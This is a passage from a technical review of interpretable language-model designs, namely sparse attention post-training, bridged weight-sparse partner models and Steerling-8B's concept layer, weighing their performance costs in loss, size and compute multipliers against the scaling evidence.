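| About 60% zeros | no estimate | 1.5, or 3.8 counting only nonzero weights | 0.3, or 0.12 counting only nonzero weights |

The range of 100 to 1,000 is a broad estimate by Gao and colleagues for their own software and hardware, and they don't break it down by model size or sparsity. It could be too high for a better implementation, perhaps by a factor of ten or more when running a finished model. It could also be too low for a readable general-purpose model, since it comes from small models trained on Python code.

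## Making an already trained model easier to read

Weight-sparse models need so much computation partly because they are trained from scratch. Researchers can instead start with a standard model that already predicts text well. They can retrain it to make part of it easier to read, while limiting how much its loss rises, or leave it unchanged and train a readable counterpart.

### Closing most of the attention connections

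An attention head connects each token to itself and to every earlier token. The softmax can make a connection's weight tiny but never zero, so a little information flows along every connection. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei et al., 2026) uses a toy model that adds two-digit numbers to show the problem. After ordinary training, information about each digit is spread over all the positions in the text. After training with a penalty on connections, each digit of the answer attends to the digits it needs, and to the carried digit only if there is one.

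To do the same in a language model, Draye and colleagues give every connection a gate that is either open or closed:

gate(i, j) is open with probability sigmoid(qᵢ · kⱼ)
output for token i = the sum over j of gate(i, j) × weight(i, j) × vⱼ

q, k and v are the query, key and value vectors that the head already computes, so the gates add no new weights. The table uses invented scores for one token that attends to three earlier tokens, in a head the same size as GPT-2's.

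| Earlier token | Score (q · k) | Attention weight | Chance that the gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| the | −3 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| ran | −4 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The attention weights alone would mix in a fair amount of "the" and "ran", but the gates nearly always block both. The gates' chances of being open add up to 1.05, which is the expected number of open connections. Training pushes this number down across the whole model.

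### A loss limit set in advance

Draye and colleagues minimise the expected number of connections on the condition that the loss stays at or below a target τ. They turn this into a single objective with an adjustable multiplier λ:

expected connections + λ × (loss − τ)

Suppose a change to the model would close 10 connections and raise the loss by 0.001 nats. The change is worthwhile if λ is 5,000, because the objective falls by 5, but not if λ is 20,000, because the objective rises by 10. The training code lowers λ while the loss is below the target and raises it when the loss goes above, so the model keeps losing connections until the loss reaches the target.

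They applied this to GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, an open model. For OLMo-7B, they trained only small additions to the weight matrices, which takes less memory than updating every weight.

| | GPT-2, 124M | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Target | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Loss after | 3.501 | 2.287 |
| Connections left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
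| Training time on one H100 chip | 7 days | 14 days |

In a text of 64 tokens, a head has 2,080 possible connections, and 0.22% is about five. Some of the closed connections probably had little effect. The softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is useful, and in the original GPT-2 much of the attention in later layers goes to the first token. In the sparse version, almost no attention goes to the first token from the sixth layer on.

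The sparse OLMo-7B scored close to the original on a range of benchmarks. Draye and colleagues also fine-tuned sparse and dense versions of LLaMA 3.2 1B on 5 billion tokens with a context of 8,192 tokens. On two tests of finding a fact in a long text, the sparse version scored 0.919 and 0.922, against 0.918 and 0.925 for the dense one. Finding one fact suits a model with few connections. Draye and colleagues call the long-text results preliminary and leave open how the method would do on tasks that need very dense attention.

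### How much performance was lost

The paper says the method doesn't sacrifice performance, but the target losses were slightly above the original ones. The rise of 0.02 nats in GPT-2 is small, but the rise of nearly 0.05 in OLMo-7B matters more because loss falls so slowly at that size. By Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, it is equivalent to using a standard model about half as large. That conversion is shaky because OLMo-7B differs so much from the models used to fit the formula, but it shows why the penalty may not be negligible even when the loss barely changes.

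The researchers also chose how much the loss could rise, so the result doesn't show how many connections would remain if no rise were allowed. They note that a tighter target makes training slower.

For GPT-2, the original model is probably too weak a baseline, because the sparse version was trained further on OpenWebText, the text used to test it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much such training can help. They made GPT-2 models easier to analyse by replacing LayerNorm's changing scale with a fixed number, one block at a time, and fine-tuning after each replacement. As a control, they fine-tuned ordinary GPT-2 models for the same number of steps.

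| GPT-2 Small | Loss on OpenWebText |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.101 |
| Without LayerNorm, fine-tuned | 3.080 |
| With LayerNorm, fine-tuned | 3.013 |

Removing LayerNorm raises the loss by 0.067 nats relative to the fine-tuned control, although the model seems to improve when compared with the original. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap with the control. If plain fine-tuning helped as much on 64-token texts, the true gap for GPT-2 with sparse attention would be about 0.11 nats instead of 0.02. OLMo-7B should be less affected because it trained on the same collection of text before and after the change.

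A low average loss on familiar text also doesn't rule out rare failures on other text. On OpenWebText, the largest model without LayerNorm, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a loss only 0.025 nats higher than its control. On the Pile, its average loss was 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences. When Baroni and colleagues removed texts containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, its loss was 2.40, close to the original model's 2.37.

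### Smaller circuits

Draye and colleagues measured the gain in readability with activation patching. They ranked attention heads by how much swapping in activations from an altered prompt changed the answer, then counted how many of the top heads were needed to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. When the task was to continue a repeated string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads and the sparse version needed 9. Most of those 9 follow a recognisable pattern in which each token attends to the position a fixed distance before it.

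The other tasks included working out which of two people receives a gift and, for OLMo-7B, filling in an argument name in a function's documentation. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. The reduction in heads is better evidence that the computation became more concentrated, because the sparse models have more than 200 times fewer open connections to begin with, and the connections in their circuits fell by a smaller factor.

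Because activation patching misses whatever the two prompts share, these circuits are probably incomplete in both kinds of model.

The method also helps trace information between features. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carry 80% of the influence from features about "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the dense model. Mapping such influence took minutes instead of hours because the calculation can skip closed connections.

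### What stays dense

Closing a connection between two tokens doesn't set any weights to zero. Each open connection still carries a dense vector that needs explaining, and the structure of the MLP layers doesn't change.

Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder to read the MLPs in GPT-2. A transcoder is a second network that imitates an MLP using many features, most of them inactive at any one time. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the imitated outputs of later layers. The published layout, with 24,576 features per layer, implies more than ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 has. Training a transcoder for OLMo-7B, the largest model in the study, would have taken too much compute, so its attention patterns are readable but its MLPs were left uninterpreted.

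Reading the neurons directly would avoid that drawback. Arora and colleagues traced how a standard model answers a question that requires identifying a city's state and then that state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for the separate steps and could change the answer by steering those neurons.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active MLP neurons for each token, around 50, and trained a small linear map to correct the output. This model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model built from transcoders, although the transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs more accurately. In late layers, over half of all transcoder activity came from features that closely matched a single neuron. The remaining features varied more between training runs, which suggests that some of them reflect the transcoder more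 than the model.

Neurons aren't a full substitute for transcoder features, though. Their strongest activations were about as clear, but across a wider range of activations they responded to several different things. Transcoders were also much better at representing two-word phrases. For 76% of the phrases tested, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself, which almost never happened with neurons.

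### Bridges to a sparse partner

Gao and colleagues tried to explain a dense model without changing it. They trained a weight-sparse model to follow the dense model's computation step by step, and connected the two models with what they call bridges, one before each attention layer and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's by applying a linear map and keeping only the largest results, and a decoder, which converts them back with another linear map.

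Training minimises the sum of four kinds of loss:

1. The ordinary loss for predicting the next token, so that the sparse model is a language model in its own right.
2. The translation error in both directions, measured as squared error relative to the size of the activations.
3. The error when the dense model runs up to some point, a bridge translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes the job.
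4. The error when the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

The last two compare the mixed model's predictions with the dense model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the dense model gives a single quote a probability of 90% and a double quote 10%, and the mixed model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.23 nats.

A model with 4 layers has 8 attention and MLP steps, so there are 256 ways to choose which of the two models carries out each step. Ideally all 256 mixtures would work, but the training covers only those that switch between models once, which Gao and colleagues describe as a first approximation.

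### Steering the dense model

If the translation works, changing one understandable channel in the sparse model should have a predictable effect on the dense one. Gao and colleagues tested this on a dense model with 4 layers. They pruned the sparse model to find its circuit for a task, chose a channel by hand, and calculated how its activation differs between two prompts. The bridge turned that difference into a change to the dense model's activations:

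change = strength × (activation on the other prompt − activation on this prompt) × the bridge's row for that channel

A strength of 0 leaves the dense model alone, and 1 applies the full difference.

In the first test, the channel distinguished single from double quotation marks. The researchers gave the dense model text that opened with a double quote and steered it towards a single quote. The model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.

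The second test paired the dense model with a different sparse model. In Python, the line "while True" should end in a colon, and "return True" should end in a new line. The sparse model had a channel that was strongly negative on lines that begin with words such as "if" and "while". When the researchers gave the dense model "return True" and steered it towards "while True", the colon became more likely, but the rise was less steep. They interpret this as a partial edit of the dense model's representation of the line. The dense model may also store that information in directions that this channel doesn't capture.

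Some success was to be expected, because the bridges are trained to preserve the dense model's behaviour when they translate a complete set of activations. That training doesn't guarantee that a single channel will be enough, so the quotation result is encouraging. But two hand-picked channels and one tiny dense model are weak evidence, and Gao and colleagues claim only that the edits were at least partly successful.

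### Which model does the explanation describe?

A channel in the sparse model that can steer the dense model has a counterpart in that model, but the two models may still compute it differently. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since different methods can produce poor predictions on the same text.

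The circuit used to choose a channel can also misrepresent the sparse model. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori found nodes whose role changed after pruning. One was negative on female names in the pruned model and positive on male names in the full one. In another pruned circuit, an attention head that normally focuses on the name gave every token equal weight. If an explanation of the dense model depends on pruning and then a bridge, either step can introduce errors.

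Sparse post-training avoids this difficulty because the readable model is the one that makes the predictions. However, findings about it may not apply to the original model. Draye and colleagues found that the most important heads in the dense and sparse GPT-2 overlapped by only 40–50%. Individual connections overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. They wanted the model to reorganise itself, so they don't consider this a failure. But the low overlap means that a developer who wants a readable model has to deploy the sparse version and accept its higher loss.

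### The cost in common units

Sparse post-training needs little extra training. Even at its theoretical peak, an H100 running for 14 days could do only about a fifth of the computation needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter. Sparse post-training doesn't make the finished model faster, because the chip still has to compute every attention score to decide which gates to open. The method's attention code ran slightly slower than the standard version.

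Bridges leave the dense model's performance intact, but a sparse model of similar ability would need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train, and also to run if someone wanted to monitor the dense model as it works. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by training the sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusals.

The conversions in the table use Besiroglu and colleagues' constants. The compute figure for OLMo-7B assumes 20 training tokens per parameter.

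| Model | Loss gap at equal size (nats) | Size multiplier | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with sparse attention, 124M | 0.02, or 0.11 if fine-tuning alone would have helped | 0.9, or 0.7 (converted) | no estimate |
| OLMo-7B with sparse attention | 0.05 | 0.5 (converted) | about 2 (converted) |
| GPT-2 without LayerNorm, 124M to 1.5B | 0.01 to 0.07 | 0.8 to 0.9 (converted) | no estimate |
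| Dense model with a bridged sparse partner | 0 for the dense model | 1 for the dense model | 100 to 1,000 for the partner |

The figures for sparse attention exclude the effect of the transcoder needed to read the MLPs, so they understate how much performance is lost in making the whole model readable. The range for bridges comes from weight-sparse models trained on their own, and matching a particular dense model at every step could be harder.

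## Concept layers and the claim of a small fixed cost

Sparse attention and bridges leave fewer parts to study, but a person still has to work out what each part means. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, tries to avoid that step by choosing labels for the parts before training. Its model Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and a layer of labelled concepts, such as "gradient descent" or "Mediterranean cuisine", between the transformer and the output layer. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs argue that this layer lowers performance by a small, fixed amount, regardless of the model's size.

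### How the concept module splits a score

The concept module takes the transformer's final vector h and estimates how strongly each concept is present, from 0 to 1. Every concept also has a fixed vector. The module multiplies each vector by its concept's strength and adds up the results, which gives k̂ for the 33,732 labelled concepts and û for 101,196 "unknown" ones that the model learns without labels. Whatever these two sums miss is the residual, ε:

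ε = h − k̂ − û
h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

As in a Backpack, no nonlinear step follows this sum, so every token score is exactly one contribution per concept plus the residual's. With invented numbers, the score for "goal" in a match report could look like this:

| Part | Strength | Effect at full strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled concept, "football matches" | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Labelled concept, "business planning" | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
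| Unknown concept | 0.7 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Residual | | | 0.9 |

The concepts supply 88% of the total of 7.4. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unknown concepts are active for any one token.

Training combines four objectives:

1. The model has to predict text. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64.
2. The labelled strengths have to match the labels. A label only states that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the training code combines the tokens' strengths into the probability of at least one occurrence. Strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6.
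3. The unknown part has to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the correct labels.
4. The labelled and unknown parts should not be correlated with each other.

The training code also randomly deletes the residual so that the model can't rely on it too heavily. For much of training, the code often replaces the model's own labelled strengths with the correct ones.

### Where the labels come from

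No suitable list of concepts existed, so Madsen and colleagues built one. A language model wrote roughly 500 million short tags for 44 million passages. The researchers grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded incoherent clusters, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus.

To test the names, the researchers showed people the words most characteristic of a concept. In a blind comparison of 34 concepts, raters gave the automatic names an average of 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names of similar but wrong concepts. The names therefore seem sensible when the words form a recognisable group, but in an earlier step with 100 concepts, people saw such a group in only 55% of their responses.

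The labels on the training text are less reliable than the names. A language model rated how relevant each assigned concept was to new passages, averaging 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means moderately present.

### What the split leaves unexplained

The module explains a prediction in terms of topics, but not how the 32 transformer layers below it arrived at those topics. If the model answers a medical question wrongly, the module might show a large contribution from a concept about drug doses without showing which step of the reasoning failed. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their guarantee covers particular questions about an output rather than every neuron and attention head.

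About 33,600 of the labels describe content, but only 80 describe tone, 38 describe demographic references and eight concern alignment. Someone looking for signs of deception therefore has few labels to work with.

The unknown concepts have no names until someone interprets them. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* interprets them by looking at which words each concept's vector promotes most. This is still post-hoc interpretation, although the vectors are part of the model.

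### The residual is a way around the bottleneck

Substituting the definition of ε into the formula for h̄ gives h̄ = h. With the residual in place, the output layer receives exactly the vector that the transformer produced, so the finished model would make the same predictions without the concept module. The exact split is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three parts would still add up to h if any other vector replaced k̂.

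The key question is how much the residual contributes. Madsen and colleagues report an average concept contribution of 0.876 for Steerling-8B, counting both known and unknown concepts. This measure adds up absolute values, so it can be high even when two parts cancel each other out. If the unknown concept in the example contributed −4.5 instead of 1.4, the score for "goal" would be 1.5 and the residual would supply 60% of it, yet the concept contribution would rise to 91%.

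In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described the company's first version, which fed only k̂ + û to the output layer, with no residual. They called the cost a "fixed tax". They compared models with and without the module at three sizes and found almost the same average accuracy on five benchmarks.

Madsen and colleagues later trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters with and without the residual. Without it, the loss was much higher from the start and remained higher. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense where guessing scores 25%, levelled off at about 31% without the residual and 36% with it. They kept the residual because they weren't sure how this penalty would grow in larger models.

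Part of the penalty may arise because the later models, to save memory, build all the unknown vectors from 256 shared directions, although h has thousands of dimensions. Without a residual, these models can represent little that the labelled concepts don't cover.

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, but benchmark answers can stay the same even when a change noticeably raises the loss. The scaling study kept the residual, so the small performance penalty it reports applies to a design that lets information bypass the concepts. A strict bottleneck seems to reduce performance much more.

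### The scaling study

Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. In each family, they trained four to six model sizes at each of four training budgets. They trained all the models on the same collection of web text.

| Models | Training budgets (arithmetic operations) |
|---|---|
| Without concepts | 6 × 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 3 × 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ |
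| With concepts | 10¹⁹, 3 × 10¹⁹, 1.1 × 10²⁰, 3.09 × 10²⁰ |

They describe this as three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets span a factor of about 50, and the only three close enough to compare directly span a factor of about ten. The range exceeds three orders of magnitude only if it includes Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²² operations.

For each family, they fitted a power law relating the best loss to training compute, C. They also fitted the usual scaling law, which includes a floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The brackets give 90% intervals.

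| Family | Exponent | Loss floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.857 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.193 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.658 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.942 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The best loss at each compute budget appears only in a plot, so the tables don't include the most important number, the gap in loss at equal compute.

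### Is the offset fixed?

The fitted slopes differ between ordinary and concept models, although Madsen and colleagues' summary on their website describes the results as "the same slope and a small constant gap". Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 13% for ordinary next-token models and by 15% for those with concepts, and the intervals for the two exponents don't overlap. The difference is larger for diffusion models. Taken literally, the exponents imply that a concept model with a loss 5% higher than its ordinary counterpart's would catch up once both used about 130 times as much compute.

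Nobody should expect that to happen. Madsen and colleagues point out that the list of concepts stays the same size, so it weighs most heavily on the smallest models. This raises their losses and makes the curve look too steep. Their parameter counts and their formula for computation show how large the burden is:

| Transformer size | Concept module's share of parameters | Computation per token, relative to no module |
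|---|---|---|
| 10M | 89% | 2.9 times |
| 85M | 55% | 1.5 times |
| 400M | 26% | 1.2 times |
| 1.5B | 12% | 1.1 times |
| 8B | 4% | 1.03 times |

At a fixed budget, the smallest concept model can train on only about a third as much text as its counterpart.

This explanation is plausible, but it undermines the evidence for a fixed cost. The observed gap combines the burden of running the module, which shrinks as models grow, with any harm from organising the model around concepts, which could shrink, stay the same or grow. If the burden fell from 0.20 to 0.05 nats over the range of the study while the harm grew from 0.02 to 0.10, the total gap would fall from 0.22 to 0.15 even though the harm had grown fivefold. Separating the two would require testing concept lists of different sizes, or comparing pairs of models with the same transformer and the same amount of training text.

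The loss floors are not good evidence either. Both next-token families predict the same text and use the same measure of loss, so their floors should be about equal, or slightly higher for the more restricted design. But the estimated floor is 0.66 nats lower with the module than without it. The intervals are wide and overlap, and the poor results of the smallest concept models have probably distorted the fit.

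Several choices in the study could also bias the gap. Every model used the same peak learning rate, though the best rate may vary with size and design. The concept models also get extra information from labels produced by other trained models, which might help them predict text. The training budgets leave out the computation needed for labelling, but this is minor. For Steerling-8B, running the labelling model over 1.5 trillion tokens would have added roughly 2% to the budget.

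Whether a fixed offset is small depends on whether it is measured in loss or in training compute. With the scaling exponent for ordinary next-token models, a standard model would need 18% more compute to make up for a 1% higher loss, so the higher loss is equivalent to wasting about 15% of the training compute. Making up for a 3% higher loss would take 1.6 times as much compute.

The cost is also fixed only if the list of concepts doesn't grow, and Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. In a model as wide as Steerling-8B, a million labelled concepts would need about 8 billion parameters, as many as the transformer has. By Madsen and colleagues' formula, they would also nearly double the computation per token.

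### Steerling-8B against its forecasts

Madsen and colleagues used the small diffusion models with concepts to forecast the loss of Steerling-8B. The simple curve predicted 2.25 nats and the scaling law with a floor predicted 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72, higher than both predictions.

They present the smaller error, 0.11 nats, as evidence that developers can plan interpretable models the same way as ordinary ones. The error is reasonable for a forecast that extends to about 250 times the largest budget in the study, but it could hide a serious penalty. By Besiroglu and colleagues' constants for ordinary models, a loss 0.11 nats higher at Steerling-8B's size and amount of training text is equivalent to using a model about a quarter as large.

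The concept module may not have caused the miss. Steerling-8B trained on a different mixture of text, and its training had a problem unrelated to concepts. The share of masked tokens rose steadily during training, an approach that had looked slightly better in small experiments. In the full run, MMLU scores began to fall once about half the tokens were masked, and ended roughly a quarter below their peak. The model is also smaller than the best size for its budget, but for an ordinary model that would add only about 0.02 nats.

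The forecast tests whether one can predict a concept model's performance from smaller concept models. An accurate forecast would not show that the performance penalty is small or fixed, because a design with a large or growing penalty could still be predictable.

### Do the concepts become clearer with scale?

The researchers also tracked four readability measures. All four improved with compute in both concept families. They made two forecasts of each for Steerling-8B, one from total compute and one from parameters and training tokens separately:

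| Measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and text | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept detection loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between labelled and unknown parts (lower is better) | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between labels and promoted words, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

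The model did better than the first forecast on dependence between the two parts, but its result was about 2.5 times the second forecast. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the more detailed fit at length but mentions only the forecast that the model beat. The detailed fit had matched the small models more closely, so its larger error is a warning against extrapolating these measures. After Madsen and colleagues later trained the model to follow instructions, dependence rose from 1.546 to 2.863, while the concept contribution and the match with labels improved slightly.

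At this precision, the loss for detecting concepts is weak evidence that the model detects them. The labelling model assigned about eight of 33,732 concepts to each test passage. If all concepts were equally common, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. Guide Labs gave better evidence in its release announcement, where a passage that contained a concept got a higher score for it than a passage without it about 96% of the time.

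The training objectives directly reward three of the four measures, so larger models with more training unsurprisingly do better on them. The match between labels and words is more informative, because ordinary training doesn't reward it directly. That match improved mainly with more text, while detection and independence improved mainly with more parameters. None of the four measures tests whether the transformer below the module becomes easier to understand.

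### Competitive with which models?

Madsen and colleagues' comparison with other developers' models is the closest thing to a measurement of the cost at 8 billion parameters. The table shows the scores on which they base their figure of "within about 10%". The last column leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven benchmarks | Average without GSM8K |
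|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 11% behind. Its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, on which it scored 44.4%, compared with 13.1% and 17.4%. It had scored 14.0% before a final training stage that included much more mathematics. LLaDA, also a diffusion model of about the same size, is the closest match, and it scores 10 points higher with about twice the compute.

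The version of Steerling-8B trained to follow instructions is further behind. On six benchmarks it averages 33.6%, while five comparable models average 45.4%.

Because the models come from different projects, these gaps don't isolate the effect of the concept module. Steerling-8B's masking problem and lack of mathematics early in training probably hurt it for reasons unrelated to the module. Measuring the module's effect would require an opaque diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the same text in the same way. Madsen and colleagues report no such model. Training a second model would be expensive, since the first stage of training alone took about 161,000 hours on A100 chips.

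Models with and without a concept layer can be compared only up to about 10²⁰ training operations, and Steerling-8B used about 760 times as many. Its moderate benchmark scores show that a concept layer works at this size, but without a matching model that lacks the layer, they can't show that the layer reduced performance only slightly. Guide Labs ran these tests itself, and it has a commercial interest in the result because its chat platform, Clarity, runs on Steerling-8B.

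### Do the labels govern the output?

A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* raises a different objection. Its author compares the concept module to a sparse autoencoder placed before the output layer, and worries that training the module's features to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. If developers train a model to satisfy an interpretability test, a good result on that test may become weaker evidence that the model is interpretable.

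Madsen and colleagues can partly answer this objection with algebra. Because the split is exact, deleting a large contribution while holding everything else fixed must change the score, so in this sense the concept does affect the output. But since h̄ = h, the transformer has already determined the prediction before the module splits the final vector. The split shows how much of that vector lies along a concept's direction, which doesn't establish that the concept caused the prediction.

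A label can also be incomplete, which Madsen and colleagues call concept leakage. In their example, a concept labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The stated contribution would still be correct, but a reader would misunderstand it.

One of their experiments shows that language-model training can make concepts drift from their labels. The match between labels and promoted words stalled at about 2.6 out of 5 when they gradually stopped substituting the correct labels during early training, but rose to about 3.7 when they kept substituting them half the time. The finished model still scored 3.77 after training without substitution at the end, so starting with the correct labels seems to have a lasting effect.

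A demonstration by Guide Labs may show leakage in practice. When asked to describe a computer scientist, the model described a man. Suppressing a concept called "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender-neutral. The concept may cover words such as "man", or it may carry gender information that isn't reflected in its name. Someone looking for gender bias might not have thought to check that label.

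Steering is a stronger test than reading contributions, because it checks whether changing a concept has the effect its name suggests. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, added concept vectors to Steerling-8B's internal activations for 100 concepts, with 20 prompts per concept. A language model judged how strongly the text expressed the intended concept, and the average score rose from 0.015 to 0.783. The text's quality score fell to 84% of its original value.

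Madsen and colleagues ran a similar test with 72 concepts, scored from 0 to 2. The first two rows give results from the end of the main training run, and the last row gives results from after the final stage.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming and describing the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after main training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
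| Steering, after the final stage | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it made the text worse. At the end of the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added the corresponding vectors. The researchers attribute this to the absence of such additions during training.

In the final stage of training, they added concept vectors at chosen tokens and rewarded the model for activating the concept and producing words associated with it. This made steering more useful without reducing benchmark scores in a smaller trial. It also makes the later steering results weaker evidence about the labels, because the model had been trained to respond to steering. A model can learn to write about football when someone adds the football vector, yet not rely on that vector in the same way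 during normal use.

The evidence therefore rules out the simplest form of the objection, that the concepts have no effect on the output. It doesn't establish that the labels are complete, or that they explain why the transformer produced the vector. A more direct test would be to give people the labels and contributions for an unmodified output and ask them to predict how the output changes when some concepts are removed, with shuffled labels as a control.

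### The cost in common units

| Model | Loss gap at equal compute (nats) | Size multiplier | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept models in the scaling study | no printed figure | no estimate | no estimate |
| Steerling-8B | no estimate | no estimate | 1.03 if the module doesn't affect the loss |

The figure of 1.03 covers only the module's extra computation, and even a small effect on the loss would matter more. By Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a loss gap of 0.05 nats would mean a size multiplier of about 0.76 for a model with 400 million parameters and about 0.48 for one with 8 billion, regardless of the amount of training text. A fixed gap in nats would therefore be equivalent to losing a larger share of the parameters as models grow.

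## Does the cost shrink or grow with scale?

A fixed loss gap in nats equals a larger share of the parameters in a larger model, so an interpretable design can keep the same loss gap as it scales while its size multiplier grows. It can also limit its performance loss by becoming less interpretable. Judging a trend therefore requires tracking the loss gap, the size and compute multipliers, and the model's interpretability separately.

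### When the gap and the multiplier disagree

Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law shows how the units come apart. If a readable and a standard model train on the same text, the data term cancels, which leaves the loss floor L∞ and the size term A/P^α. A readable design could change these in several simple ways:

- Constant gap: L∞ + δ + A/P^α. The floor rises by a fixed amount δ.
- Constant multiplier: L∞ + A/(mP)^α. The model always performs like a standard model m times its size.
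- Changed exponent: L∞ + A′/P^α′. The loss falls at a different rate as the model grows.

Each pattern in the table starts from the same point, a gap of 0.05 nats at 1 billion parameters, where the readable model performs like a standard model 32% smaller. Each cell gives the loss gap, then the size multiplier. The last column lowers the exponent from 0.34 to 0.32.

| Parameters | Constant gap | Constant multiplier | Exponent of 0.32 |
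|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.05 / 0.83 | 0.11 / 0.68 | 0.07 / 0.78 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 / 0.68 | 0.05 / 0.68 | 0.05 / 0.68 |
| 10 billion | 0.05 / 0.45 | 0.02 / 0.68 | 0.03 / 0.59 |
| 100 billion | 0.05 / 0.22 | 0.01 / 0.68 | 0.02 / 0.52 |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.005 / 0.68 | 0.01 / 0.45 |

With a constant gap, the readable model at 100 billion parameters performs like a standard model 78% smaller. With a constant multiplier, the gap falls from 0.05 to about 0.01 nats over the same range. In the last column, the gap shrinks but the multiplier gets worse, so whether the cost falls or rises with scale depends on which measure is used.

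If the gap stays at 0.05 nats, no readable model, however large, could match a standard model of more than about 316 billion parameters trained on the same text, because the standard model's size term is then below 0.05 nats. The compute multiplier also grows with size, from 1.5 at 1 billion parameters to almost 6 at 100 billion, assuming Besiroglu and colleagues' constants and 20 training tokens per parameter.

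Small errors in the exponent change the result a lot. If it were 0.36 instead of 0.32, the readable model would overtake the standard one at around 740 billion parameters. All these figures extend the formula well beyond the models it was fitted to, so they are illustrations of the arithmetic, not forecasts.

Some of the results on real designs show the same disagreement between measures. Elhage and colleagues found that the penalty for SoLU without the extra LayerNorm was greater for larger models, but they measured it in model size. If the penalty was 30% at 1 billion parameters and 50% at 50 billion, the loss gap would have fallen from about 0.046 to 0.025 nats. Between the small and large versions of the ParityTransformer, the loss gap and the compute multiplier fell, but the size multiplier got worse. The ParityTransformer's baselines are too uneven for any of these three trends to be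 reliable.

### Does the model stay readable?

SoLU with LayerNorm loses almost no performance at any size, but its gain in readable neurons was smaller in the largest model. If that drop is real, the method improves interpretability less as models grow, for the same negligible loss in performance. CRATE's lead over GPT-2 in readability also shrank as the models went from 3 to 12 layers.

Wider weight-sparse models have lower loss and smaller circuits, which suggests to Barez and colleagues that increasing size and sparsity together could produce models that are both capable and readable. But these wider models have the same number of nonzero weights, and Gao and colleagues struggled to keep circuits simple when they added more.

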